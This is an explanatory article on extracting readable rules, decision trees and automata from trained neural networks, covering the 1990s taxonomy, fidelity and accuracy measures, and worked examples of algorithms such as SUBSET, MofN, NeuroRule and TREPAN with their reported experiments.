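# Decompositional and pedagogical rule extraction from neural networks, from the 1990s to transformers

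## What does it mean to extract rules from a neural network?

Rule extraction means producing a readable symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes, such as a list of if-then rules, a decision tree or a short program. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives good answers on a set of examples. Anyone with access to the network can read the weights, but can learn very little from them about how the network reaches a decision.

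Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces work on the problem to the expert systems that Stephen Gallant built in 1988. These systems used a neural network as their knowledge base and a separate routine to extract rules that explained the network's inferences. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found that research surged in the 1990s, declined, and then picked up again in recent years. Most of the methods they found suit small networks with few layers.

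People wanted rules for several reasons, most commonly to explain a network's answers. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way to explain their outputs. Medical diagnosis is the usual example, since a doctor needs grounds for trusting an answer. Another reason was to discover regularities that a network may have learned from the data but nobody had noticed. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, adds that people can reuse rules in ways that they cannot reuse weights. They can apply part of a solution to a related task, edit a single rule, or translate the rules into a database query and run it in place of the network. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, compares extraction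 to decompiling software. An engineer can check the recovered rules against a specification, although this does not prove that the network meets it.

One objection to rule extraction is that the rules could be learned directly from the data, without a network. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, presses this objection against methods that treat the network only as a source of answers, because they have to relearn what the network has already learned. Craven answers that on some problems networks generalize better than the learning methods that produce rules. Zhou accepts the consequence that people should use another technique where it is more accurate. But this exchange only concerns people who want an accurate and readable model. Someone who has to understand a particular network already in use gains little from rules learned from the data,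 because those rules describe the data and may differ from what the network does.

### Units, layers, recurrent networks and transformers

The basic component of a network is the unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes this total, the net input, through an activation function. For inputs a₁ to aₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

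net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

output = f(net input)

The simplest activation function f is a threshold, which gives 1 when the net input is above zero and 0 otherwise. Many networks of the 1990s used the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−net input)), a smooth version of the threshold with outputs between 0 and 1.

Designers arrange units in layers. The input layer holds the features, such as a patient's age or cholesterol level, and the output layer gives the answer. Any layers in between are hidden layers. Without them, a network can only draw a straight boundary between its classes (a flat one when there are many features), so it cannot compute something as simple as "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Hidden units remove this limit by computing intermediate quantities for the output layer to use.

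They are also the main reason weights are hard to read. Craven points out that the effect of one input may depend on the values of others, so the same input can raise the output in one case and lower it in another. A network also tends to spread a meaningful concept over many hidden units, each of which takes part in many concepts. The number of weights adds to the difficulty, since the typical network of 1996 had hundreds or thousands and large language models today have billions.

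A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it computes new values for its hidden units from the current symbol and the units' previous values. These values are the network's state, which carries information from earlier in the sequence.

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such step-by-step state. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, or list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both operations add their results to the position's existing vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the final layer, a language model converts the vector at the last position into a probability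 for each possible next token.

### Extracting rules from a single unit

Craven illustrates the task with a single threshold unit. It has five Boolean inputs, x₁ to x₅, each either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the output y is 1 when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0.

Start with x₁. If it is false, the total can never exceed 4 + 4 − 9 = −1, so every rule for y must include x₁. If it is true, the total starts at 6 − 9 = −3 and needs more than 3 from somewhere else. With both x₂ and x₃ true it rises to 5, and even a true x₅ only brings it down to 1. With just one of the two true it reaches 1, which is enough as long as x₅ is false. With neither, it stays at −3 or below. The input x₄ has no effect at all. That leaves three rules, in which ← reads "if", ∧ reads "and" and ¬ reads "not":

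y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃

y ← x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅

y ← x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₅

A rule is valid when it holds for every setting of the inputs it leaves out. To test the middle rule, fix x₁ and x₂ at 1 and x₅ at 0, which gives 6 + 4 − 9 = 1. The free inputs x₃ and x₄ can add anything from 0 to 4, so the total lies between 1 and 5 and the unit always fires. (Craven's thesis gives 6 as the most that the free inputs can add. With weights of 4 and 0 the correct figure is 4, as Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, have it in their version of the example.) The same calculation shows what happens when the rule loses a condition:

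| Conditions | Total from the fixed inputs and bias | Range over the free inputs | Valid rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ | 5 | 1 to 5 | yes |
| x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₅ | 1 | 1 to 5 | yes |
| x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ ¬x₅ | 1 | 1 to 5 | yes |
| x₁ ∧ x₂ (without ¬x₅) | 1 | −3 to 5 | no |
| x₁ ∧ ¬x₅ (without x₂) | −3 | −3 to 5 | no |
| x₂ ∧ ¬x₅ (without x₁) | −5 | −5 to 5 | no |

For example, without the condition ¬x₅, the rule would cover the input in which x₁, x₂ and x₅ are true and x₃ is false. The total for that input is 6 + 4 − 4 − 9 = −3, so the unit stays off. Because no condition can be removed, the rule is as general as possible.

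Together the three rules cover exactly the 8 of the 32 possible inputs that turn the unit on. Any network with discrete inputs and a fixed list of output classes has an exact rule set, because the number of possible inputs is finite and each input can have its own rule. With 50 Boolean inputs, however, that list could have more than 10¹⁵ entries, so the hard part is finding a description short enough to read.

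Most networks output one or more numbers rather than a single yes or no, so an extracted rule describes the network together with the procedure people use to turn those numbers into an answer. They might count any output above 0.5 as a yes, or take the class whose output unit has the highest value.

### What form can the rules take?

The rules above are conjunctive rules, which fire when all of their conditions hold. An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N listed conditions hold. In Craven's unit, making x₂ true, making x₃ true and making x₅ false each raise the total by 4, so the three conditions are interchangeable, and one rule can do the work of three:

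y ← x₁ ∧ (at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, ¬x₅})

MofN, one of the best-known early algorithms, looks for groups of similar weights so that it can write one M-of-N rule in place of many conjunctive rules. The number of rules replaced grows quickly with the number of conditions. A single 5-of-10 rule, which is satisfied when at least five of its ten conditions hold, replaces 252 conjunctive rules.

A decision tree is a series of tests. The reader starts at the top, follows the branch that matches the outcome of each test, and finds the answer at the end of the path. A tree for the same unit could test x₁ first and output "off" if it is false. Otherwise it would test x₂, then x₃, and then x₅ in the cases that remain open. This tree contains six tests, because x₃ and x₅ each appear on two branches. Every path through a tree amounts to a conjunctive rule, as Al Iqbal notes, so converting a tree into rules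 is easy.

Rules and trees of this kind cannot handle sequences of unlimited length. The survey *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* describes how researchers have mostly extracted finite state machines from recurrent networks. These are usually deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA has finitely many states, reads a string symbol by symbol, and accepts or rejects it. For example, a DFA that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It changes state at every 1, stays in the same state at every 0, and accepts the string if it ends in "even so far".

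Programs are the most flexible form of extracted rule. They can count, compare positions and store intermediate results, so they suit transformers well. Some work on extracting them uses RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

### The 1995 taxonomy

By the mid-1990s there were enough methods to need sorting. The scheme of Andrews and colleagues, which later authors still use, compares them on five criteria:

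- expressive power, meaning the form of the extracted rules;
- translucency, or how far the method looks inside the network;
- the quality of the rules;
- computational complexity, or how the work grows with the size of the problem;
- portability, meaning whether the method works on different types of network or needs one with a special design or training procedure.

These criteria are not independent. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) criticizes an early five-part scheme of this kind because the expressive power of rules strongly affects their quality. For example, allowing M-of-N conditions for Craven's unit reduces three rules to one without changing any output.

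Translucency became the criterion that most later surveys sort by. At one end of the scale are decompositional methods, which derive rules from individual units and weights and then combine them. Craven calls these "local" methods and gives a network with three hidden units as an example. The output rule is y ← h₁ ∨ h₂ ∨ h₃, where ∨ reads "or", and the hidden units have the rules h₁ ← x₁ ∧ x₂, h₂ ← x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ and h₃ ← x₅. Substituting these into the output rule gives a description in terms of the inputs alone:

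y ← (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ x₅

The substitution only works if each hidden unit is close to fully on or fully off, so that a true-or-false symbol can stand for it.

At the other end are pedagogical methods, Craven's "global" methods. They ignore the internals and learn rules from the network's outputs on chosen inputs, as Craven's own algorithm TREPAN does when it builds a decision tree. In this role the network is known as an oracle. Because pedagogical methods need only inputs and outputs, they are highly portable, and Diederich describes their use on support vector machines, a different type of classifier altogether. (Current writing on explainable AI uses "local" and "global" in another sense: a local explanation covers one decision and a global one covers the whole model.)

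Eclectic methods fall between the two, combining queries with some use of the internals. DEDEC, which Tickle helped develop, analyses the weights to find which inputs matter, then learns rules about those inputs from examples. The categories can overlap. Al Iqbal presents an algorithm called HERETIC as eclectic because it trains a decision tree to imitate each unit instead of analysing that unit's weights. But HERETIC also works unit by unit and combines the results by substitution, as decompositional methods do.

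### How good is a set of rules?

The 1995 scheme breaks rule quality down into accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the rules give the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which they give the same answer as the network. Zhou defines both formally. In slightly simpler notation, let X be the set of test inputs, R(x) the answer of the rules, N(x) the answer of the network and h(x) the correct answer. Then:

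accuracy = (number of x in X with R(x) = h(x)) / (number of x in X)

fidelity = (number of x in X with R(x) = N(x)) / (number of x in X)

Suppose an algorithm found only the first two of the three rules for Craven's unit. It would miss the two inputs in which x₁ and x₃ are true and x₂ and x₅ are false, so its fidelity over all 32 inputs would be 30/32, or about 94%. If the network was wrong about those two inputs and right about the rest, the incomplete rules would be 100% accurate, and adding the missing rule would raise their fidelity to 100% but lower their accuracy to about 94%. Which score matters more depends on whether the aim is to understand the network or to replace it. A high fidelity score can also mislead, because a rule set that always answered "off" would agree with this unit on 24 of the 32 inputs.

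Extraction is consistent if the rules from two training runs on the same task classify new examples in the same way, even though the runs usually end with different weights.

Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four to measure. Researchers usually count the rules and the conditions in each rule, but as *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) points out, "small enough" is hard to define and depends on whether the reader is an expert. Size also doesn't show whether the conditions mean anything. In experiments that Diederich reported in 2008, the rules extracted from a classifier that identified who wrote business news articles did very well by this measure, with seven rules and 17 conditions in total. A similar classifier for topics produced a rule with eleven conditions, each an upper limit on the frequency of a single word stem, such as "jordan", "posit" or "hous". An article that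 meets all eleven is classified as not being about the target topic. A reader can check each condition against an article and still not understand why together they rule the topic out.

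## How do decompositional methods read rules from individual units?

A decompositional method repeats the analysis of Craven's five-input unit for every hidden and output unit in a network, then substitutes the resulting rules into one another. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, set out two assumptions behind this approach. The first is that every unit's output is always near 1 (on) or near 0 (off). Each link into a unit then carries either its full weight or nothing, so the method can find the unit's rules by finding which sets of weights add up to enough to turn it on. The second is that training doesn't change what each unit means. The rule for a unit that stood for "fever" before training can then keep that label, so a doctor can read it.

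Neither assumption holds for networks in general. Craven objects that hidden units often use intermediate values. Output units do too when there are many classes, because the answer then depends only on which output is highest. Towell and Shavlik thought the on-or-off assumption was fairly harmless, since a small change to the logistic function makes it steeper and pushes outputs towards 0 and 1. They relied on a special way of building the network to keep the units' meanings stable.

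### Building the network from rules

That method is KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). It turns an expert's rules into a network, then trains the network on examples to correct the rules' mistakes. Extraction then turns the corrected network back into rules. Mooney and Shavlik later reviewed 1990s research on revising hand-written rules to fit data, the field KBANN belongs to.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the translation. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a link into that unit, with a weight of 4 for an ordinary condition and −4 for a negated one. They subtract the bias instead of adding it, so a unit turns on when its weighted inputs total more than the bias. (Written this way, Craven's unit has a bias of 9.) For a rule with P ordinary conditions, KBANN sets the bias to (P − ½) × 4. Take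 the rule

a ← b ∧ c ∧ d ∧ ¬e.

Here P is 3 and the bias is 10. When all the rule's conditions hold, the inputs total 12, which is 2 above the bias, and the logistic function outputs 0.88. If one condition fails, the total drops to 8 and the output to 0.12. So even a newly built unit is only roughly on or off. During extraction, Towell and Shavlik multiply the net input by 5, which moves the two outputs to within 0.0001 of 1 and 0.

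When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule with more than one condition its own hidden unit. It links these hidden units to a unit for the conclusion, which has a bias of only 2 so that any one of them can turn it on. The extra units are necessary. Suppose one rule has conditions 1, 2 and 3 and another has conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If all seven fed directly into the conclusion's unit, no bias would let either rule turn it on without also letting unwanted combinations such as 1, 3, 4 and 7 do so.

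At this point the network gives the same answers as the expert's rules. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero between neighbouring levels, so that training can learn conditions the expert missed. It trains the network by backpropagation, the standard way to adjust weights to reduce errors.

This makes stable meanings much more plausible than in a network with random starting weights. Every unit built from a rule has a name from the start, and its important links begin with the same weight, well apart from the rest. Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that meanings usually survived. They also describe an optional penalty on weights that move far from their starting values. However, when an expert's rule set lacks a necessary concept, training alters existing units to make up for it, and their labels become misleading.

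### Searching for subsets of links

The most direct way to find a unit's rules is to try combinations of its incoming links. SUBSET, Towell and Shavlik's version of this idea, works in three stages, which are easy to follow on Craven's unit with its weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4:

1. Find sets of positive links whose weights total more than the bias. With a bias of 9, these are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}, which total 10, and {x₁, x₂, x₃}, which totals 14.
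2. For each set, find the smallest sets of negative links that could cancel the surplus. The two pairs have a surplus of 1, so x₅ alone can cancel it. The set of three has a surplus of 5, which x₅ cannot cancel.
3. Write a rule for each positive set, adding conditions that rule out the cancelling sets. This gives the same three rules as before.

The signs of the weights greatly reduce the search. An input with a positive weight can only help turn the unit on, so the search can ignore its negation, and the reverse is true of a negative weight. Craven calculates that this reduces the number of possible rules for n inputs from 3ⁿ to 2ⁿ. That number still doubles with each extra input, so every practical version of the search stops early. SUBSET, for example, limits how many sets it collects for each unit.

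*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced KT, which instead limits the number of conditions in a rule. KT finds both confirming rules, which support a conclusion, and disconfirming rules, which count against it. Fu tried it on a network that detected wind shear, a sudden change in wind, from infrared sensor readings.

Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano published a related search method in 1988, for a medical diagnosis network. Towell and Shavlik group it with the subset methods, but Craven classes it as global because it tests each rule on the whole network. The method considers only combinations of conditions that occur in the training examples, and it sets separate limits on the number of ordinary and negated conditions. To test a rule, it turns on the inputs that the rule requires, leaves all others off, and checks that the network gives the expected class. It then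 turns on the inputs that the rule forbids and checks that the class changes.

Craven shows how this test can accept a rule that is too general. Suppose the network follows y ← x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ ∧ ¬x₄, but the search allows only two negated conditions. The test may then accept y ← x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, because x₄ stays off throughout, so its effect never appears.

Subset search also produces far too many rules. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still obtained more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units. Much of this is repetition. In Craven's unit, one M-of-N rule could replace all three conjunctive rules. Towell and Shavlik kept seeing the same pattern in SUBSET's output, which gave them the idea for MofN.

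### How MofN works

MofN finds such rules by grouping links with similar weights. It has six steps:

1. **Cluster the weights.** Each link into a unit starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average them.** Every link in a cluster receives the cluster's average weight.
3. **Eliminate clusters that do not matter.** Some can never change whether the unit turns on, and arithmetic is enough to show this. For the others, the algorithm sets a cluster's contribution to zero on each training example in turn. It removes the cluster if the unit never switches between on and off as a result.
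4. **Re-optimize the biases.** The earlier steps may have changed when a unit turns on. The algorithm therefore freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, using the steeper logistic function.
5. **Write the rules.** Each unit becomes one rule, which compares a weighted count of true conditions with the bias.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, the algorithm replaces the weights and bias with plain M-of-N conditions.

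Step 3 takes a shortcut by testing clusters only on training examples, so the rules leave out any cluster that matters only for inputs unlike those in the training set, even though that cluster still affects the network's output.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a unit with seven links and a bias of 10.9. Three of the weights lie between 6.0 and 6.2 and the other four between 1.0 and 1.2, so the first two steps produce three links of 6.1, from inputs A, C and F, and four of 1.1. The weak links can add at most 4.4 between them:

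| Strong inputs that are true | Total with no weak inputs true | Total with all weak inputs true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

With one strong input on, the unit's total input is at most 10.5, and with two it is at least 12.2. Any bias between those totals therefore gives the same rule, "at least 2 of {A, C, F}", whatever the weak inputs do, so MofN can safely drop the weak cluster. With a bias of 10, arithmetic alone would not justify dropping it, because one strong input and all four weak ones would turn the unit on.

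Simplification takes more work when two clusters remain. The 1993 paper gives this rule, in which A is true if

10.0 < 5.1 × (number true of B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true of X, Y, Z).

Two conditions from the first group total 10.2, which is enough. One from the first group and two from the second total 12.1, but one from each total only 8.6. With none from the first group, all three from the second are necessary, and they total 10.5. The single inequality therefore becomes three rules:

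- A ← at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}
- A ← at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} ∧ at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}
- A ← X ∧ Y ∧ Z

These would expand to 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 ordinary conjunctive rules. If a rule would need more than five simpler ones to replace it, MofN leaves its weights and bias in place.

### Tests on DNA sequences

Towell and Shavlik tested both algorithms on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to tell 53 promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene, from 53 other sequences. Each sequence was 57 nucleotides long. The second problem involved splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA while making a protein. The network had to distinguish two kinds of junction from sequences that contained neither, and Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples drawn at random from 3,190.

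The experts' rules were poor classifiers. The promoter rules classified all 106 sequences as non-promoters, so they were 50% accurate, and the splice-junction rules were 61% accurate. To measure how much training and extraction improved accuracy, Towell and Shavlik ran tenfold cross-validation ten times. Each run splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

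On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks they came from, and significantly more accurate than the SUBSET rules. They also beat three methods that produce rules without a neural network: C4.5, which learns decision trees from data; LINUS, which gives C4.5 the expert's conclusions as extra features; and EITHER, which edits the expert's rules directly. The figures for EITHER came from its developer's thesis rather than a new run. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5, LINUS and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and only SUBSET did much worse.

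Promoters may suit MofN particularly well because a protein attaches to a promoter when enough chemical bonds form at several possible sites, which is close to an M-of-N rule. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that DNA analysis may be an ideal case for their method and that two DNA tasks cannot show how well it works on other kinds of problems.

The difference in size was much larger. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the experts had written, with about as many conditions. This comparison slightly favors MofN because Towell and Shavlik counted its rules before simplification, which can turn one rule into several.

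MofN extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. One requires at least two of three named nucleotides to be in place, and none from a list of harmful substitutes. But five of the nine still contain weights and thresholds, and Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky". The set does make clear that the trained network ignored the expert's rules about the twist of the DNA helix. EITHER dropped the same rules and LINUS seldom used them, so their absence probably reflects the data rather than the extraction method.

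Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, using the training examples. They reported separately how often the rules matched the network when it was right and when it was wrong:

| Task | Method | All training examples | Network correct | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
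| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The promoter figures for MofN do not quite fit together, because an average of 98% and 10% cannot come to 99%.)

The last column matters to anyone who wants to use rules to find a network's mistakes. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a wrong network must be right. The MofN rules therefore gave the correct answer on about 90% of the examples that the network got wrong, and a person reading them would see little sign of those errors. This is hard to see in the overall scores because the networks made few mistakes on their training examples, which also means that the percentages in the last column are based on few examples.

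The extracted rules are probably more accurate because extraction removes the parts of the network that cause errors. Training can leave many small weights that fit accidents of the training data, and MofN discards most of them. In Towell and Shavlik's earlier tests, the extracted rules were more accurate than the networks on both DNA tasks. When they changed training to reduce overfitting, the networks improved, the rules stayed about the same, and the rules' advantage was no longer significant.

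They found further support in the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible examples described by features such as head shape and jacket colour. They built KBANN networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rules, then measured how many training examples were needed to classify all 432 correctly. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the MofN rules needed fewer training examples than the network. When the rules classified every example correctly and the network did not, the network had made no errors on its training examples, and small stray weights had caused its errors on the rest.

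The same experiment exposed a weakness of KBANN. In the harder problem, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. With 7 of the 15 damaged rule sets, the network could not learn its training examples, though an ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the examples. The wrong rules had given the KBANN networks starting weights that training could not correct, and in these cases both algorithms usually failed to recover the right concept.

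### Making ordinary networks easier to read

MofN needs a network built from rules, because random starting weights do not usually end up in neat clusters. Craven and Shavlik later removed this requirement with MofN-SWS, which encourages weights to cluster during training. Reinhard Blasig also changed the training to suit the extraction. His method, as Craven describes it, pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. A unit with such values translates directly into a single rule, much as a new KBANN unit does.

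*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) starts with an ordinary network with one hidden layer, removes most of its links, and then allows each remaining hidden unit a few distinct values instead of just on and off. It needs no expert rules, and it doesn't need names for the hidden units because combining the rules eliminates them.

In their main example, the network had to recognize the members of an artificial group from nine attributes, including salary, age and the value of their house. The group consisted of people under 40 with salaries from $50,000 to $100,000, people from 40 to 59 with salaries from $75,000 to $125,000, and people of 60 or over with salaries from $25,000 to $75,000. The network had 87 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. (The paper gives the number of links as 386, but a fully connected network of this size has 356.)

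During training, a penalty pushed unimportant weights towards zero. The pruning algorithm then removed links whose weights were too small to change an answer, retrained the network, and repeated this as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. Only 17 links, seven inputs and three hidden units remained, and the pruned network was right on 96.3% of the 1,000 training examples.

The hidden units could still take any value from −1 to 1. Lu and colleagues grouped the values that occurred on the training examples, replaced each with the average of its group, and checked that the network remained accurate. If accuracy had fallen too far, the algorithm would have tried again with narrower groups. One hidden unit ended up with two possible values and the others with three each, which gave 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations. The network assigned 5 of these to the target group, and three rules were enough to describe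 them:

- unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is −1;
- unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 1 and unit 3 is −1;
- unit 1 is −1, unit 2 is 0 and unit 3 is 0.24.

Lu and colleagues then found which inputs produce each of these values. Unit 2, for instance, had only two inputs left, and its value was 0 when both were off. They substituted these conditions into the three rules and discarded a result that required someone to be both under 40 and at least 60. This left four rules and a default that placed everyone else outside the group. The four rules match the original definition, although one is redundant because the others cover everyone it describes. C4.5 needed 18 rules for the same task.

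That comparison favors the network, which received the right dividing lines in advance. Before training, Lu and colleagues divided salaries into bands of $25,000 and ages into bands of ten years, and every boundary in the group's definition falls on the edge of a band. C4.5 had to estimate its thresholds, such as $98,469, from the data.

The pruned networks were not generally more accurate than C4.5 either. Across eight such tasks, they did better on three test sets, worse on four and equally well on one. Lu and colleagues point out that their 90% limit allowed pruning to sacrifice some accuracy, and that a higher limit would keep more links and probably give more complicated rules. The rules describe the pruned and retrained network, which may give different outputs from the originally trained network, and the paper does not report the rules' fidelity to that original.

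Pruning may also leave a hidden unit with too many inputs for its rules to be readable. In that case, NeuroRule trains a small additional network to predict the unit's grouped values, prunes it, and extracts rules from it in the same way, repeating the process if necessary. Most of the problems Lu and colleagues solved did not need this step, but a genetic classification task with 60 attributes did.

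## How do pedagogical methods learn rules by querying the network?

Pedagogical methods avoid assumptions about hidden units, but early ones, such as Saito and Nakano's, had to search through a huge number of candidate rules. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) instead treated extraction as a learning problem, where the target is the network's behaviour and the network serves as the oracle. In their experiments, this was more efficient than searching.

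Most learning algorithms are limited to a fixed set of examples. When the oracle is a network, labeling new examples takes little computation, so an algorithm can get more wherever it has too few.

The 1994 method used subset queries, which test a rule by checking whether every input in some region belongs to a given class. This is difficult to check when the network has hidden layers. Craven gives this as one reason why the next algorithm, TREPAN, uses only membership queries, each of which obtains the network's answer for one chosen input.

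### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Like C4.5, it builds a decision tree from the top down, choosing a test for each node and dividing the inputs between the branches.

TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs. The decision tree has to describe the network, including its mistakes, so if the network misdiagnoses a patient, the tree is trained on the wrong diagnosis.

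In an ordinary tree learner, each test divides the examples into smaller groups, so the tests near the bottom are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by setting a minimum number of inputs for each node, which was 1,000 in the 1995 experiments and 10,000 in Craven's thesis. If only 40 training examples reach a node and the minimum is 1,000, TREPAN creates another 960 inputs and labels them with the network.

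These new inputs must satisfy all the tests on the path to the node, and they should resemble real data so that the tree is most faithful where real cases are likely to occur. TREPAN therefore estimates from the training data how often each feature takes each value, using a smooth curve for continuous features, and draws each feature's value separately. This ignores connections between features, so it could produce unrealistic inputs, such as a pregnant man. As a partial remedy, the thesis version makes new estimates at a node if the training examples that reach it differ significantly from those higher up the tree.

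M-of-N tests make drawing inputs harder, because an input can satisfy them in several ways. Craven gives an example with two features: x₁, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and x₂, which is true half the time. To reach the node, an input must satisfy both x₁ > 0.4 and "at least 1 of {x₁ < 0.6, x₂}". Once x₁ is above 0.4, the condition x₁ < 0.6 holds with probability 1/3 and x₂ with probability 1/2. TREPAN picks one of these two conditions to enforce, with proportional probabilities (2/5 and 3/5), and draws everything else at random. This only approximates the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although Craven describes it as that distribution. In this example, 40% of the inputs drawn satisfy both x₁ < 0.6 and x₂, but the correct share is 25%.

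TREPAN also has to decide which node to expand next. It scores each candidate by

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is thus the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node. A node with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 95% scores 0.02, so TREPAN would first expand a node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 70%, which scores 0.03. If someone stops the process early, the tree has already dealt with the largest sources of disagreement.

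### Choosing one split by hand

To choose a test, TREPAN finds the best test on a single feature and then tries to improve it by adding conditions. Each addition either leaves M unchanged or raises it by one. The thesis version compares tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the class. For a group of inputs in which a share pⱼ belongs to class j, the uncertainty is

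info = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

which is 0 when all inputs belong to one class and 1 when two classes are equally common. The gain is the uncertainty before the split minus the weighted average afterwards.

Take Craven's five-input unit again, and suppose that the tree has already tested x₁. Of the 16 possible inputs with x₁ true, 8 turn the unit on, so the uncertainty is 1. Testing x₂ sends 8 inputs down each branch. The unit is on for 6 of the 8 with x₂ true and for 2 of the 8 with x₂ false. Both groups have an uncertainty of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19. Testing x₃ or x₅ gives the same gain, and testing x₄ gives none. Starting from x₂, the search continues as follows:

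| Test | Unit on, among inputs that pass | Unit on, among inputs that fail | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 |
| at least 1 of {x₂, x₃} | 8 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x₂, x₃} | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x₂, x₃, ¬x₅} | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

Adding ¬x₅ to either of the two middle tests can produce the last test, which separates the classes perfectly. The finished tree has two tests, while a tree with one feature per test needed six.

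With real data, a search like this can keep finding tiny improvements that are due to chance. The thesis version therefore adds a condition only if it changes the split by a statistically significant amount.

### When to stop

A node becomes a leaf, with a fixed answer, when TREPAN is confident that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven derives how many inputs must agree, without exception, before TREPAN can draw this conclusion:

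number of inputs = z²(1 − ε) / ε.

Here ε is the share of exceptions to tolerate, and z depends on the required confidence. The 1995 experiments set ε to 0.05 and confidence to 95%, so z is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 inputs. A sample of that size can miss rare exceptions. If 1% of a leaf's inputs belong to another class, 52 random draws will include none of them about 59% of the time.

TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a user-set size limit. The limit was 15 internal nodes (nodes with a test) in 1995 and 31 in the thesis. The thesis version sets some data aside to measure the tree's fidelity after each expansion, and returns the tree with the highest fidelity.

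### The 1995 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognizing promoters among 468 DNA sequences, recognizing DNA that codes for proteins among 20,000 sequences, and predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. They compared it with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, Murphy and Pazzani's tree learner, which uses M-of-N tests but no network. All figures are averages over test sets:

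| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

On every task, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. This partly answers the objection that people could learn the rules from the data without a network. But Craven chose these tasks because networks did better on them than tree learners, so the results show what extraction can gain when the network has an advantage, but not how often it has one.

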